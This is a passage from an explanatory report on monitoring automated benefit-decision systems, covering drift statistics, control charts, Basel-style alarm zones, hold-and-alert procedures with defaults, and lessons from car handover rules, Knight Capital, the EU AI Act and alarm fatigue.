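| 100 to 250 | 30% | 26% | 0.006 |
| 250 to 400 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
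| Over 400 | 10% | 14% | 0.013 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.019 |

By the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.10 means little shift and one above 0.25 calls for action. The agency's PSI is 0.019, even though its error rate has doubled. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, points out that people use these benchmarks without considering how often they raise false alarms or miss real changes. Solozobov makes a similar complaint about the 0.2 cut-off common in finance.

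The cut-off should depend on the number of cases. When nothing has changed, PSI is roughly a chi-squared variable, with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of bands, multiplied by (1/N + 1/M), where N and M are the two sample sizes. With four bands and 10,000 claims in each sample, PSI exceeds 0.0016 by chance in only one week in 20, so a PSI of 0.019 is very strong evidence of a change. With 100 claims in each sample, PSI exceeds 0.16 by chance equally often, so 0.019 is well within the range expected when nothing has changed.

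A stricter cut-off would give a large agency alarms for harmless changes, such as students claiming in the summer. Missing a harmful change is worse. After a change in the law like the one in Section 1, PSI stays at 0 while the system continues to refuse people unlawfully. Solozobov tested for this problem by introducing artificial drift into a set of about 590,000 card transactions. A combination of indicators detected every case in which the inputs changed, but none in which only the link between inputs and right answers changed, which no method that uses only inputs could have detected.

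Some methods try to separate harmful from harmless change without knowing the correct answers. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents one based on disagreement between models. It has guarantees under certain assumptions, but its detection rate varied noticeably between runs. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue for separate statistical tests for a change in the data and a loss of performance. The agency should therefore run an extra audit when PSI is high, and use only the audit to judge whether the system has got worse.

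### A control chart for the audit

A control chart plots a measurement over time against a limit that chance alone would rarely exceed. The agency plots the number of errors in each week's 200 audited outputs. At the normal 4% it expects 8 errors. The standard deviation, the typical size of a chance variation, is

√(200 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 2.8.

The limit is customarily set three standard deviations above the average. Here the limit is 16.3 errors a week, so the alarm goes off at 17. If the error rate hasn't changed, this happens in about 0.3% of weeks, or once in a little over six years.

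If the error rate doubles to 8%, the audit finds 16 errors in an average week, one fewer than the 17 that trigger the alarm. The chance of finding 17 or more in any given week is 43%, so the alarm takes 2.3 weeks on average to go off. The agency issues about 400 extra wrong decisions in each of those weeks, or about 920 by the time the alarm goes off.

A smaller rise does more damage. At 6%, the weekly chance of an alarm is under 10% and the average wait for one is 10.6 weeks. The agency issues 200 extra wrong decisions a week during that time, about 2,100 in total.

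One remedy is a larger sample, and another is a cumulative-sum chart, which adds up small excesses over several weeks instead of judging each week alone. Each week the agency takes the previous total, adds the number of errors, subtracts 12 (halfway between the 8 it normally expects and the 16 it fears) and resets the total to 0 if it is negative. The alarm goes off when the total reaches 6. Starting from 0, weeks of 14, 13 and 15 errors bring the total to 2, 3 and then 6, which sets off the alarm even though no single week reached 17.

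| Chart | Average weeks to a false alarm (4%) | Average weeks to an alarm at 6% | Average weeks to an alarm at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 outputs, alarm at 17 | 330 | 10.6 | 2.3 |
| 400 outputs, alarm at 28 | 290 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| 200 outputs, cumulative sum | 550 | 8.0 | 2.1 |

The cumulative sum takes no staff time and is better than the simple chart in every column, though the gain is small when the error rate doubles suddenly. Doubling the sample helps far more, but the agency has only 260 spare reviews a week and would have to find the other 140 by no longer reviewing 28 flagged claims a day. If it chose the least risky claims, which have about a 7% chance of error, roughly ten more errors a week would go out. The larger sample saves about 420 wrong decisions each time the error rate doubles, so using it permanently is worthwhile only if the rate doubles at least once every 40 weeks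 or so. Using it for only a few weeks after a worrying result would let out far fewer extra errors.

*ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed design for software that coordinates hospital care, uses a cumulative-sum chart and sets a new baseline whenever the model, the policies or the care pathway changes. This is sensible because an old baseline is of little use for judging a new model. But if each update makes the system slightly worse, the baseline can rise from 4% to 5% to 6% without triggering an alarm. The agency should therefore also keep a fixed ceiling that updates cannot change.

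### Fixing the consequence in advance: the Basel rules

People can still disagree about what to do after an alarm. Bank regulators have limited such disagreement by writing the consequence into the rule. Large banks may use their own models to calculate how much capital they need against trading losses. Each day the model estimates a loss that the bank should exceed on only one day in 100. A day with a larger loss counts as an exception, so an accurate model should have about 2.5 exceptions in a year of 250 trading days.

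The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international standards for bank supervision, sorts the yearly count into zones. These were the figures in the version current in August 2026:

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier on the model's capital figure |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 |

In the red zone, the supervisor may also forbid the bank to use the model.

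The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains why there are three zones. A single limit that rejected every model with five or more exceptions would reject an accurate model 10.8% of the time. It would also pass a model that is wrong on 3% of days, three times the intended rate, 12.8% of the time. Raising the limit to seven cuts the false rejections to 1.4% but passes the bad model 37.5% of the time. Because no single limit makes both errors rare, the committee created a middle zone in which the bank faces some penalty and the supervisor asks for more information.

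The rule for a single trading desk is closer to what a benefits agency needs. If a desk has more than 12 exceptions in 12 months against the one-in-100 loss, or more than 30 against the one-in-40 loss, the bank must calculate that desk's capital by the regulators' standardised approach. The replacement method already exists when a desk fails, and the other desks keep their models. The 12-exception limit is lenient, though. By the committee's probabilities, a model with exceptions on 5% of days, five times too many, would stay within it in about half of all years.

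Two details are worth copying. First, if the bank can't produce the loss or the model's figure for a day, that day counts as an exception. In the example agency, busy auditors might finish only 100 of the 200 claims, so a doubled error rate would produce about 8 errors, which looks normal. Counting each missing audit as an error would prevent this. The second detail is the rule for returning to a model. Desks must also pass a test that compares the risk model's profits and losses with those from the bank's own valuation of its positions. A desk in the red zone of that test can't return to its model until it is back in the green zone and has met the limits on exceptions over the past 12 months.

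### Warning, restriction and stop

The agency can build its own zones by the same method. The committee starts the amber zone at the smallest number of exceptions that an accurate model would not exceed in at least 95% of samples, and the red zone at the equivalent number for 99.99%. For 200 audited outputs and a normal error rate of 4%, the amber zone starts at 13 errors and the red zone at 20. The control chart's threshold of 17 falls in the amber zone.

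| Level | Errors in 200 | Chance in a week at 4% | Chance in a week at 8% | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 13 or more | 6% | 82% | The system owner looks for a common cause, and the next audit covers 400 outputs |
| Restriction | 17 or more | 0.3% | 43% | The system stops deciding the kinds of claim in which the errors occur |
| Stop | 20 or more | 0.02% | 18% | The system makes no further decisions until staff find the cause |

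A warning will occur about three times a year even when nothing is wrong, so the response to it has to be minor. A stop leaves 1,700 claims a day undecided, so it needs far stronger evidence. If the error rate triples to 12%, the audit will reach the stop level of 20 errors in about 84% of weeks. If the rate only doubles to 8%, reaching that level would take more than five weeks on average. That is too long, so the agency should also stop the system after two restriction-level weeks in a row.

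The stop level also makes sense only if staff make better decisions than the system. Caetano and colleagues note that an organisation may be "in the dark" about the quality of its people's decisions too if it doesn't measure them. The agency should audit some manual decisions in the same way, or it may replace a system that has an 8% error rate with staff whose error rate it has never measured.

### Triggers that need only one event

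Counting errors makes sense only for mistakes the agency expects. Of 2,000 outputs a day, 80 are normally wrong, so one more error doesn't show that the system is failing. But if a rule causes an unlawful refusal, it will keep causing them, so the agency doesn't need to wait for 16 more before it acts.

*Policy Cards* (2025) separates the two kinds of trigger in a design for software that takes in hospital patients. Some limits apply to averages over 30 days, such as a median of 15 minutes to hand a patient to a clinician. Other events count as a failure the first time they happen and start the plan for withdrawing the software. These include any diagnosis or prescription that the software issues on its own and any triage without the patient's vital signs.

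The agency's list would be short:

- A change in a law or policy that one of the rules applies.
- A decision that a court, a tribunal or the agency's own lawyers find unlawful because of a rule, rather than a one-off mistake in the data.
- A change to the model or the data feed that nobody has tested.
- An automated refusal of a kind that the agency has reserved for people.

The usual response to these events should be to restrict the decisions they affect, as with the refusals between 400 and 450 in Section 1. Stopping the whole system is right when nobody can yet tell which decisions are affected.

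### A stable average that hides a failing group

Suppose 100 of the 2,000 daily claims come from people with a foreign pension. A pension office abroad changes its statements, the software misreads them, and the error rate for these claims rises from 4% to 24%. In the same month, the agency fixes an unrelated fault, and daily errors among the other 1,900 claims fall from 76 to 56. The total is still 80 errors a day, so the control chart still shows the normal 4%.

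The weekly audit includes about ten of these claims and finds two or three errors among them. Staff could easily miss this or put it down to bad luck. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes the same pattern in medicine, where a system's overall accuracy can hold steady while it serves certain ethnic groups badly.

A separate chart solves the problem for any group the agency has thought of. If the agency audits 50 foreign-pension claims a week, it expects 2 errors and sets the alarm at 7. At a 24% error rate, it would find about 12 errors, and the alarm would go off in the first week about 97% of the time. The extra audits over-represent one group, so the agency must leave them out of the overall error count or give them less weight.

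The agency can't do this for every group. Twenty groups would need 1,000 audits a week, nearly four times the spare capacity. Each chart would also have a 0.36% chance of a false alarm in a normal week, so 20 charts would have a 7% chance, or about one false alarm every 14 weeks. The agency could keep permanent charts for the two or three groups that a wrong refusal would hurt most and audit the others in rotation, each for a few weeks a year.

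Overturned decisions and complaints can help find the groups nobody has thought of. They are more useful for this than for measuring the overall error rate, because a cluster points to a cause. Twelve letters in a week that all mention a foreign pension are a good reason to audit 50 such claims, even though 12 letters among 10,000 decisions cannot be used to estimate that rate.

### What studies of working systems have found

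There is little evidence on how well any of this works outside tests. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. Of the 78 that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated it on a live system. Only two sources monitored changes in the link between inputs and correct answers, a kind of drift that input measures can't detect. The review also found that detection and alerting are often automated, while people still do much of the investigating and responding.

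Many organisations don't plan for monitoring. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release.

*A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports a small pilot that led to a change. The intensive care unit at the University Hospital of Bern used a model that warned of circulatory and respiratory failure. After clinicians said that it raised many alarms just after patients arrived, the researchers reviewed the logged alerts for 212 admissions. The hospital then stopped showing physicians alerts from the first hour after admission. The pilot covered only one unit over three months, and a count of alerts can't establish whether any of the withheld alerts were needed.

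### Fixing thresholds before launch, or judging at the time

The main reason to fix thresholds before launch is that the people who must act on an alarm have reasons not to. Restricting the system means backlogs, overtime and an awkward conversation with a minister. Staff can nearly always find an explanation for a bad week, and sometimes it is true. The Basel rules deal with this by requiring a bank to document and explain every exception while still counting it. A bank may leave an exception out of the bank-wide count only if the loss comes from a risk for which it already holds enough separate capital and the supervisor does not object. A fixed threshold also lets staff prepare for what happens when it is crossed, and lets outsiders check whether the agency did what it said it would.

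One objection to setting a threshold is that the agency knows little about the system's error rate before launch. If it tests the system on 1,000 claims and finds 40 errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 2.8% to 5.2%. If the rate is 5%, the alarm at 17 will go off falsely about every 40 weeks instead of every 330. Participants in workshops described by Rao and colleagues named baselines and thresholds as an unsolved problem. Bankers have objected on similar grounds. A director at ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade body, told Markets Media that the Basel test comparing two profit figures had not been properly tried out and could fail models that have no flaw. ISDA represents the firms that would pay if a model failed the test, but the statistical point is sound.

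Another objection is Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people are under pressure to control it. An auditor who has counted 16 errors by Friday afternoon and has one doubtful claim left knows that marking it as an error will cross the threshold. The agency can reduce this pressure by not telling auditors the running total. Fixed thresholds also can't cover failures that nobody anticipated.

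These objections are mostly about the number chosen, while the argument for fixing thresholds is mostly about who may set them aside, so the agency can largely satisfy both. It can get a better baseline by running the system alongside staff for some weeks before launch, with its outputs held. It can also set a date, say three months after launch, to revise the limits, and forbid any revision while an alarm is active. After that, the fixed threshold should be a minimum, and the system owner may restrict the system earlier on a hunch. Setting an alarm aside should require written reasons and the agreement of somebody outside the team that runs the system.

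The arrangement will sometimes restrict a system that was working properly. At the 17-error level, the agency can expect this about once in six years if its baseline is right, and it causes a few days' backlog in some kinds of claim. By comparison, a doubled error rate that somebody explains away for a month leads to 1,600 wrong decisions.

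## Alerting staff before a decision takes effect

The flag, the hold and the alert protect a claimant only if they happen in a fixed order, with time limits and a plan for when nobody responds.

### From check to release

At the example agency, the software decides claims between 9:00 and 17:00. A separate program sends the day's letters and payment orders at 18:00. A doubtful claim goes through these steps:

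1. The software produces an output and checks it against the 6% case threshold and the fixed rules, such as a missing payslip.
2. If the output fails a check, the software flags it and puts it on hold.
3. The sending program leaves out every held output, so no letter or payment order goes out.
4. An alert goes to the case officer on duty.
5. The officer acknowledges it within an hour. If not, it passes to a second officer, and after another hour to the continuity manager.
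6. The officer releases the output or replaces it, and records the reason. If nobody acts, a default applies.

The hold in step 3 works best if the sending program sends only outputs marked "clear". If it sends everything except outputs marked "hold", a fault that deletes the marks will send the doubtful letters too.

Outputs without a flag also wait until 18:00, which gives the agency time to react to problems with the whole system. If an audit alarm goes off at 15:00, the software has made about 1,500 decisions that day, and staff can still hold all of them. The wait delays each claimant's decision by a few hours. A card payment or a share trade can't wait that long, so those systems need automatic limits that take effect before anyone intervenes.

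Step 5 needs several levels because the agency sends 248 case alerts a day. If each person misses one alert in ten, about 25 a day pass to the second officer, two or three reach the continuity manager, and one goes unanswered about every four days. This assumes people miss alerts independently, but a network fault or a public holiday can make all three unavailable at once, so unanswered alerts will tend to come in batches.

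### Choosing what happens if nobody answers

The agency has to choose the default in advance, because it applies only when nobody is available to choose. If managers never discuss it, the default will be whatever a programmer wrote.

The right default depends on how much harm a delay does, which differs between grants and refusals. As in Section 2, suppose that a wrong refusal costs 400 units, a wrong payment 100 and a review 10, and that officers get 1% of claims wrong. Suppose also that each day without money costs a person who qualifies 5 units, and that 23% of held grants and 23% of held refusals are wrong.

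- **A held grant.** Paying it without a review has an expected cost of 23. Waiting t days for a review costs 11 for the review and the officer's possible mistake, plus 77% × 5 for each day, or 11 + 3.85t. Waiting is cheaper only if the review comes within about three days.
- **A held refusal.** Sending it without a review has an expected cost of 92. Waiting costs 14 + 1.15t, because only the 23% who qualify lose money by the delay. Waiting is cheaper for up to 68 days.

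A refusal should never take effect just because nobody answered the alert, but a held grant should go out if nobody is likely to review it within three days. The agency should count only the wait still to come, because it can't recover the days a claimant has already waited. When the queue exceeds three days' work, the agency should therefore pay newly flagged grants immediately, if the law allows it.

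These results depend on how much harm a day's delay is assumed to do. For a claimant with no other money, the figure might be 20 instead of 5, which would reduce the limit for a held grant to less than a day and the limit for a held refusal to 17 days. The agency should do the calculation for its most vulnerable claimants as well as for the average one.

Holding a refusal indefinitely also harms the claimant, who has nothing to appeal against without a decision, and the sum leaves out this harm. The agency could give the senior official a list of every refusal held for more than five days, and make interim payments where it has the power to. It should also test the default by sending a test alert to an officer who is away and checking that the letter is not sent.

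### How a car hands control back to its driver

Rules for cars set out this sequence to the second. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h without input from the driver, on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand". The text in force from January 2023 sets these limits:

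| Time since the demand | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Give a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and suspend films or other activities on its built-in screens |
| By 4 seconds | Escalate the warning, with vibration unless the car is stationary |
| From 10 seconds | If the driver has not taken over, begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre" that brings the car to a stop |

The system keeps driving in the meantime. After a severe failure it may begin the manoeuvre immediately.

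Several of these rules would work in an office. The car checks that the driver is available before it needs them. If it has not detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movement, in the past 30 seconds, it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it demands that the driver take over. The agency can similarly check the rota to avoid sending alerts to someone on leave. The car also checks that the driver has taken over. In most cases the driver must be holding the wheel, and if that is their only response, the car must also confirm that they are attentive. Clicking "acknowledge" on 20 alerts in a minute is much weaker evidence of attention, so the agency should count an alert as acknowledged only when the officer opens the claim.

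When the system knows about an event in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h the car covers about 360 metres in 10 seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the hardest normal braking that the regulation allows for the manoeuvre, takes another 9 seconds and about 160 metres. The demand must therefore come at least 520 metres before the exit. An agency can work back from a known date in the same way.

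Stopping by default can also be dangerous, since a stationary car on a motorway is a hazard. The regulation therefore requires the car to stop wherever the risk is lowest in the circumstances. Afterwards the car may not move off without the driver, and nobody can reactivate the system until the engine has restarted. An agency's hold likewise needs to stay in place until a person lifts it, even if a program restarts overnight.

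### Three kinds of alert

Alerts about one doubtful claim, the whole system and a changed rule need to go to different people and contain different instructions.

| | One doubtful claim | System fault or outage | Rule the software doesn't yet follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who receives it** | The case officer on duty | The system owner, with a copy to the continuity manager | The system owner, and every officer who decides the affected claims |
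| **What is wrong** | Recorded income is four times last month's | The audit found 17 errors in 200 outputs, and the limit is 17 | The weekly limit is 450 from 1 July, and the software still uses 400 |
| **Which cases** | One claim number | All outputs of the affected kind since the last good audit | Refusals with income between 400 and 450, for periods from 1 July |
| **What to do** | Check the payslip and decide the claim | Hold the affected outputs and look for a common cause | Decide these claims by hand under the new limit |
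| **By when** | Acknowledge in an hour and decide by 16:00 | Acknowledge in 10 minutes and decide before 18:00 | From 1 July until the system owner confirms the update |
| **If nobody answers** | A refusal stays on hold, and a grant goes out if the queue is over three days | Affected refusals stay on hold, and grants go out | The affected refusals go on hold on 1 July |
| **Where staff log it** | The claim's record | A register of incidents | The history of the rule, and the record of each claim decided by hand |

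The same costs determine the default during a system fault. If the error rate has doubled to 8%, paying a grant without review costs 8 units and reviewing it costs 11, while a refusal costs 32 without review and 14 with it. The default is therefore to pay grants without review and to review refusals. If the fault mainly produces wrong grants, the agency would have to recalculate.

Software that has crashed can't report its own failure, so a separate program should check that outputs are still arriving and alert staff when they stop. That alert should go by telephone or text message if the agency's email runs on the same network as the claims system.

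The third kind of alert, for a changed rule, comes mostly from people. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's non-binding guidance of March 2025 says agencies should have interim strategies for when the system fails or can't be updated immediately. Managers can then set up "workarounds", telling officers about the problem and how to remedy it. The guide also suggests the in-system alerts and partial switch-offs mentioned in Section 1. Agencies can issue the alert while still uncertain what has changed, since the guide refers to rules that "might have changed".

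An alert on an officer's screen protects only claimants whose claims an officer looks at. When software refuses a claimant on 430 a week without staff involvement, nobody sees the alert, and the agency can prevent the mistake only by turning off that kind of refusal. An agency with a fully automated stream should therefore always both alert staff and turn off the affected refusals.

The alert should also say what work to drop if the workaround takes more time than staff have. Suppose 30 refusals a day fall between 400 and 450 and officers have to decide them by hand. Officers already review 248 flagged claims a day and audit 40, so the total rises to 318, which is 18 more than they can handle. If the alert tells them only to decide the 30 claims, each officer will choose privately what to leave undone. It should also tell them to skip the 18 flagged claims with the lowest estimated risk.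 Each of these has about a 7% chance of error, so skipping them lets through roughly one more wrong output a day until the update arrives.

A change in the law is a planned event, so the deadline for preparing for it can be set in advance. Suppose a new law takes effect on 1 July, and it takes two working days to switch off one kind of refusal and another three to test the change. The system owner then has to confirm the new rule at least five working days before 1 July. If she hasn't, work on the switch-off starts without her confirmation.

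For all three kinds, the log should show when the alert went out, who acknowledged it and when, what they decided and why, and whether the default applied. The Ombudsman's checklist asks for a similar tamper-proof record of who created, changed and finally decided a case, with times and dates. Without the times, the agency can't count how many alerts went unanswered.

### A good alert and a bad one

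This is a bad alert about the claimant from Section 1, whose monthly pay the software read as weekly:

> To: income-team-all
> Subject: Warning 4417
> INC_VAR limit exceeded, record 48213. This is an automated message. Please do not reply.

The software detected the problem, and the message is accurate. But it goes to a group, so each member can assume a colleague has dealt with the problem. The reader has to know what INC_VAR means and can't tell whether the refusal has gone out. The message also contains no request for action.

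A better version is longer but takes less time to act on:

> To: Dana Reid, case officer on duty
> Claim 48213 is on hold. No letter has gone out.
> The recorded income is 900 a week, up from 208 a week last month.
> Please open the payslip, check the amount and the pay period, and decide the claim yourself.
> Acknowledge by 11:00 and decide by 16:00. If you can't, choose "pass on".
> If nobody decides by 16:00, the claim goes to the continuity manager and stays on hold.
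> If you have seen the same problem on another claim today, tell the system owner.

The sentence about whose decision it is follows the Ombudsman's advice that a system should expressly tell officers when the final decision is a matter for their judgement. The last line is there because a case officer may be the first to notice a silent failure, as in Section 1, and an agency shouldn't rely on every officer thinking to report it.

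### Knight Capital's 97 emails

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a software fault that its computers had been reporting by email for an hour and a half. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, described what happened in the order that settled its case against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

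In late July, Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked his work. The new code reused a software switch that had previously turned on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the missed server, the switch still turned on Power Peg. Power Peg had originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but a change in 2005 had disabled the count it relied on, and Knight had not retested it.

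Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the order router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them. After the opening, the eighth server received 212 customer orders and kept sending new orders long after it had filled them. It made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and Knight lost about $10 million a minute.

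The SEC concluded that a procedure for feeding these emails into Knight's monitoring could have prevented the losses. That seems right, but reading the emails might not have been enough. Someone who knew that Power Peg had been out of use for nine years could have taken "Power Peg disabled" as good news. The message contained no instruction, deadline or indication that one server was running the wrong code.

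After trading began, senior staff at Knight saw large holdings build up in one account, but their monitoring screen didn't show the limits, so they had to memorize them. The screen sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account had a limit of 2 million dollars, but that limit wasn't connected to anything that could block further orders.

Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its technicians looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began to malfunction in the same way. An alert about a system fault should therefore include a safe first action that staff have agreed on and tested beforehand. At Knight, that would have been disconnecting the router from the market. Section 6 covers who may order such a stop.

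Even with a perfect alert, giving the recipient five minutes to acknowledge it would have cost Knight about 50 million dollars. The SEC therefore also faulted Knight for having no automatic limit at the last point before orders left the firm. Knight checked orders earlier in the process, but the fault arose after those checks. Comparing the orders that entered the router with those that left it would have exposed the problem, since 212 went in and millions came out. The agency can make a similar check at little expense by having its sending program refuse to send more letters or payments than the number of claims the software decided that day.

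### What the EU AI Act requires

Under the European Union's AI Act, staff who oversee a "high-risk" AI system, meaning one that could seriously affect people's safety or rights, must have the information and the power to do so. These duties apply from December 2027 at the earliest. The Act separates the provider, which supplies a system, from the deployer, which uses it. Article 13, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* reproduces, obliges the provider to give the deployer instructions for use. Among other things, these must cover:

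- the accuracy found in testing, and any known circumstances that could affect it
- known or foreseeable circumstances in which use of the system could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
- where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people
- how to interpret the output
- changes to the system that the provider has planned in advance
- the measures for human oversight, and how to collect and read the logs

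An agency can build much of its alerting from this list. If the provider knows that accuracy falls on scanned payslips, the agency can flag every claim that includes one. If the provider announces a planned change, the system owner can warn officers beforehand.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, which has the text as amended in July 2026, requires that a system enable the people overseeing it to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt the system with a stop button or something similar, and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months. That minimum is short for a benefits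 agency, given that VA was still sending letters with an omission four years after an analyst reported it.

Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 requires an alert about an individual case, a time limit for answering or a default if nobody answers. An agency could give its officers good instructions, training and a stop button, and still send every doubtful letter at 18:00. The exception is that deployers of systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This is in effect a compulsory hold, although EU or national law can lift it for police, border and asylum work where the rule is considered disproportionate.

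The Act also leaves out much ordinary software. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce an output, so a program that only applies rules written by people may fall outside it. The program with the outdated income limit would then be outside the Act too, even though its error affects the claimant on 430 a week in the same way.

### Should the reviewer see the output first?

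Dana Reid can learn from the better alert above what is doubtful about the claim, but not that the system refused it. That omission was deliberate, though there is a reasonable case for mentioning the refusal.

An officer who knows the system's answer may look for reasons to agree with it, which is the argument for hiding it. The formula in Section 2, 10 + 40p, gives the agency's cost when the officer misses one wrong output in five. On an average flagged claim, where the chance of error p is 23%, that cost is about 19 units. If the work takes the same time, an officer who decides from scratch and is wrong 1% of the time costs the agency 12 units.

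Deciding a claim from scratch may take longer than an ordinary review, because an officer who can see how the system reached its answer can go straight to the doubtful step. An ordinary review takes 10 units of staff time, and deciding from scratch is worth up to 8 + 40p units. That limit is 17 units for an average flagged claim but only 10.4 for one at the 6% threshold. If deciding from scratch took 50% longer than an ordinary review, the 248 flagged claims would take as much time as 372 ordinary reviews, and officers have time for only 300. The agency could then decide only the riskiest claims from scratch.

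Another objection is that hiding the system's output may deprive the officer of useful information, such as a match with a tax record the officer would never have opened. The alert to Dana Reid avoids most of this problem by giving her the conflicting figures without the conclusion. Some outputs have to be shown, though. Nobody can verify that two photographs show the same person without knowing which two the system matched, although the software can still withhold its confidence score.

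Under Article 14, overseers must be able to interpret and override the output, so they have to see it at some point, but the provider and deployer decide whether that happens before or after the decision takes effect.

For refusals, the agency should have the officer record a decision before seeing the system's output, and compare the two before anything goes out. If they agree, the decision can go out that evening. If they differ, the officer reviews the claim again and explains the choice in writing, or passes the claim to a colleague. For grants, where a missed error costs a quarter as much, it is easier to justify showing the output from the start.

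These proposals assume that officers miss one wrong output in five when they see the answer first, and the agency can check this on its own staff. For a month, it could hide the output on a random half of its flagged claims (about 2,480 claims) and show it on the rest. If officers do miss one in five, they will overturn about 18% of the outputs they see, while their decisions will differ from about 23% of the hidden ones. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 2.5 percentage points between groups of that size. If no gap appears, the agency can show officers the output and save their time.

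## Whether staff notice and act on alerts

The alert about claim 48213 protects the claimant only if Dana Reid reads it, works out the answer herself and is willing to contradict the software. The same goes for the other 247 flags that day. An organisation that points to human review as its safeguard is making an argument with four premises:

- Staff notice the alert.
- They can judge the case independently of the system.
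- They have enough time.
- They have the authority to disagree with the system, and they use it.

If all four of these conditions are met, few flagged errors will take effect. But officers will catch an error only if all four are met for that claim. If each were met for 90% of flagged errors, independently of the others, officers would catch only 66% of them (0.9⁴), or about 37 of the 56 that the example agency flags each day.

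### Alarm fatigue and the cry-wolf effect

Some of the best evidence on whether staff notice alerts comes from hospitals, where software warns doctors about risky prescriptions and records whether they override the warning and go ahead anyway. In earlier research cited by the review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, override rates for drug-interaction warnings ranged from 49% to 96%, with a median of 87%.

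Alarm fatigue is a loss of attention caused by too many alerts, while the cry-wolf effect is a loss of attention caused by false ones. An officer who gets five alerts a day can't be suffering from alarm fatigue, but will still learn to dismiss alerts if they are nearly always wrong. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alerts make overriding a habit, so that clinicians dismiss true ones as well. The evidence on volume alone is weaker. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a study of British hospitals in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than nurses who got fewer than 10. The study relied partly on self-reports and compared the nurses at a single point in time, so it can't establish that the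 alerts were the cause.

A high override rate doesn't prove that staff ignore alerts. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. The most common reason they gave, in 283 cases, was that they would measure the blood pressure again. Rechecking may have been the right clinical decision, or doctors may have picked that reason because it was the quickest way to close the alert.

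The example agency has the same difficulty, because 77% of its flagged outputs are correct and officers should release them. The release rate is still useful, because officers who miss half of the flagged errors will release 89% of flagged outputs instead of 77%. If the agency distributes flags at random, an officer who handles about 250 in a month would rarely stray more than five points from 77% by chance, so a rate of 89% is a reason to look at that officer's reviews.

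Narrow alerts seem to hold people's attention better. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers an alert for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, and the rate was 60% in both 2020 and 2024. Emergency doctors accepted 96% of these alerts, but family and internal medicine doctors accepted only 48%.

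Staff who do respond may notice only what the alert points to. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an older experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for small growths. The last scan included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average growth, and 83% of the radiologists missed it. Dana Reid's alert to check the payslip may similarly make her less likely to notice a mistake elsewhere in the claim. Its instruction to "decide the claim yourself" is supposed to prevent that.

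### What the process industries learned

Refineries and chemical plants had to deal with too many alarms decades ago. In 1994, lightning disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and for several hours an alarm came every two or three seconds. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* reports that several operators failed to notice a vessel filling with liquid. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had 275 alarms to deal with. The vessel overflowed, and the plant exploded.

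Plants now mostly follow one of three documents. EEMUA 191 is a British guideline first published in 1999, now in its fourth edition (EEMUA, 2024). ISA-18.2 is an American standard from 2009, and the international standard, IEC 62682, is almost the same. *Alarm management questions that everyone asks* (Dunn and Sands, 2020), by the co-chairs of the ISA-18.2 committee, explains that under both standards an alarm signals a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response. A message that needs no response is not an alarm, and the plant should remove it from the alarm system. In a process called rationalisation, a team reviews the alarms and records the consequence of ignoring each one, the time available to respond and the action the operator should take.

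EEMUA 191 defines an alarm more loosely, but ABB's *Alarm Management* (2021) lists a defined response for every alarm among its aims. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, has the same rule, and its *Why is alarm management an issue?* adds that the operator must have enough time to carry out the response before the situation gets worse.

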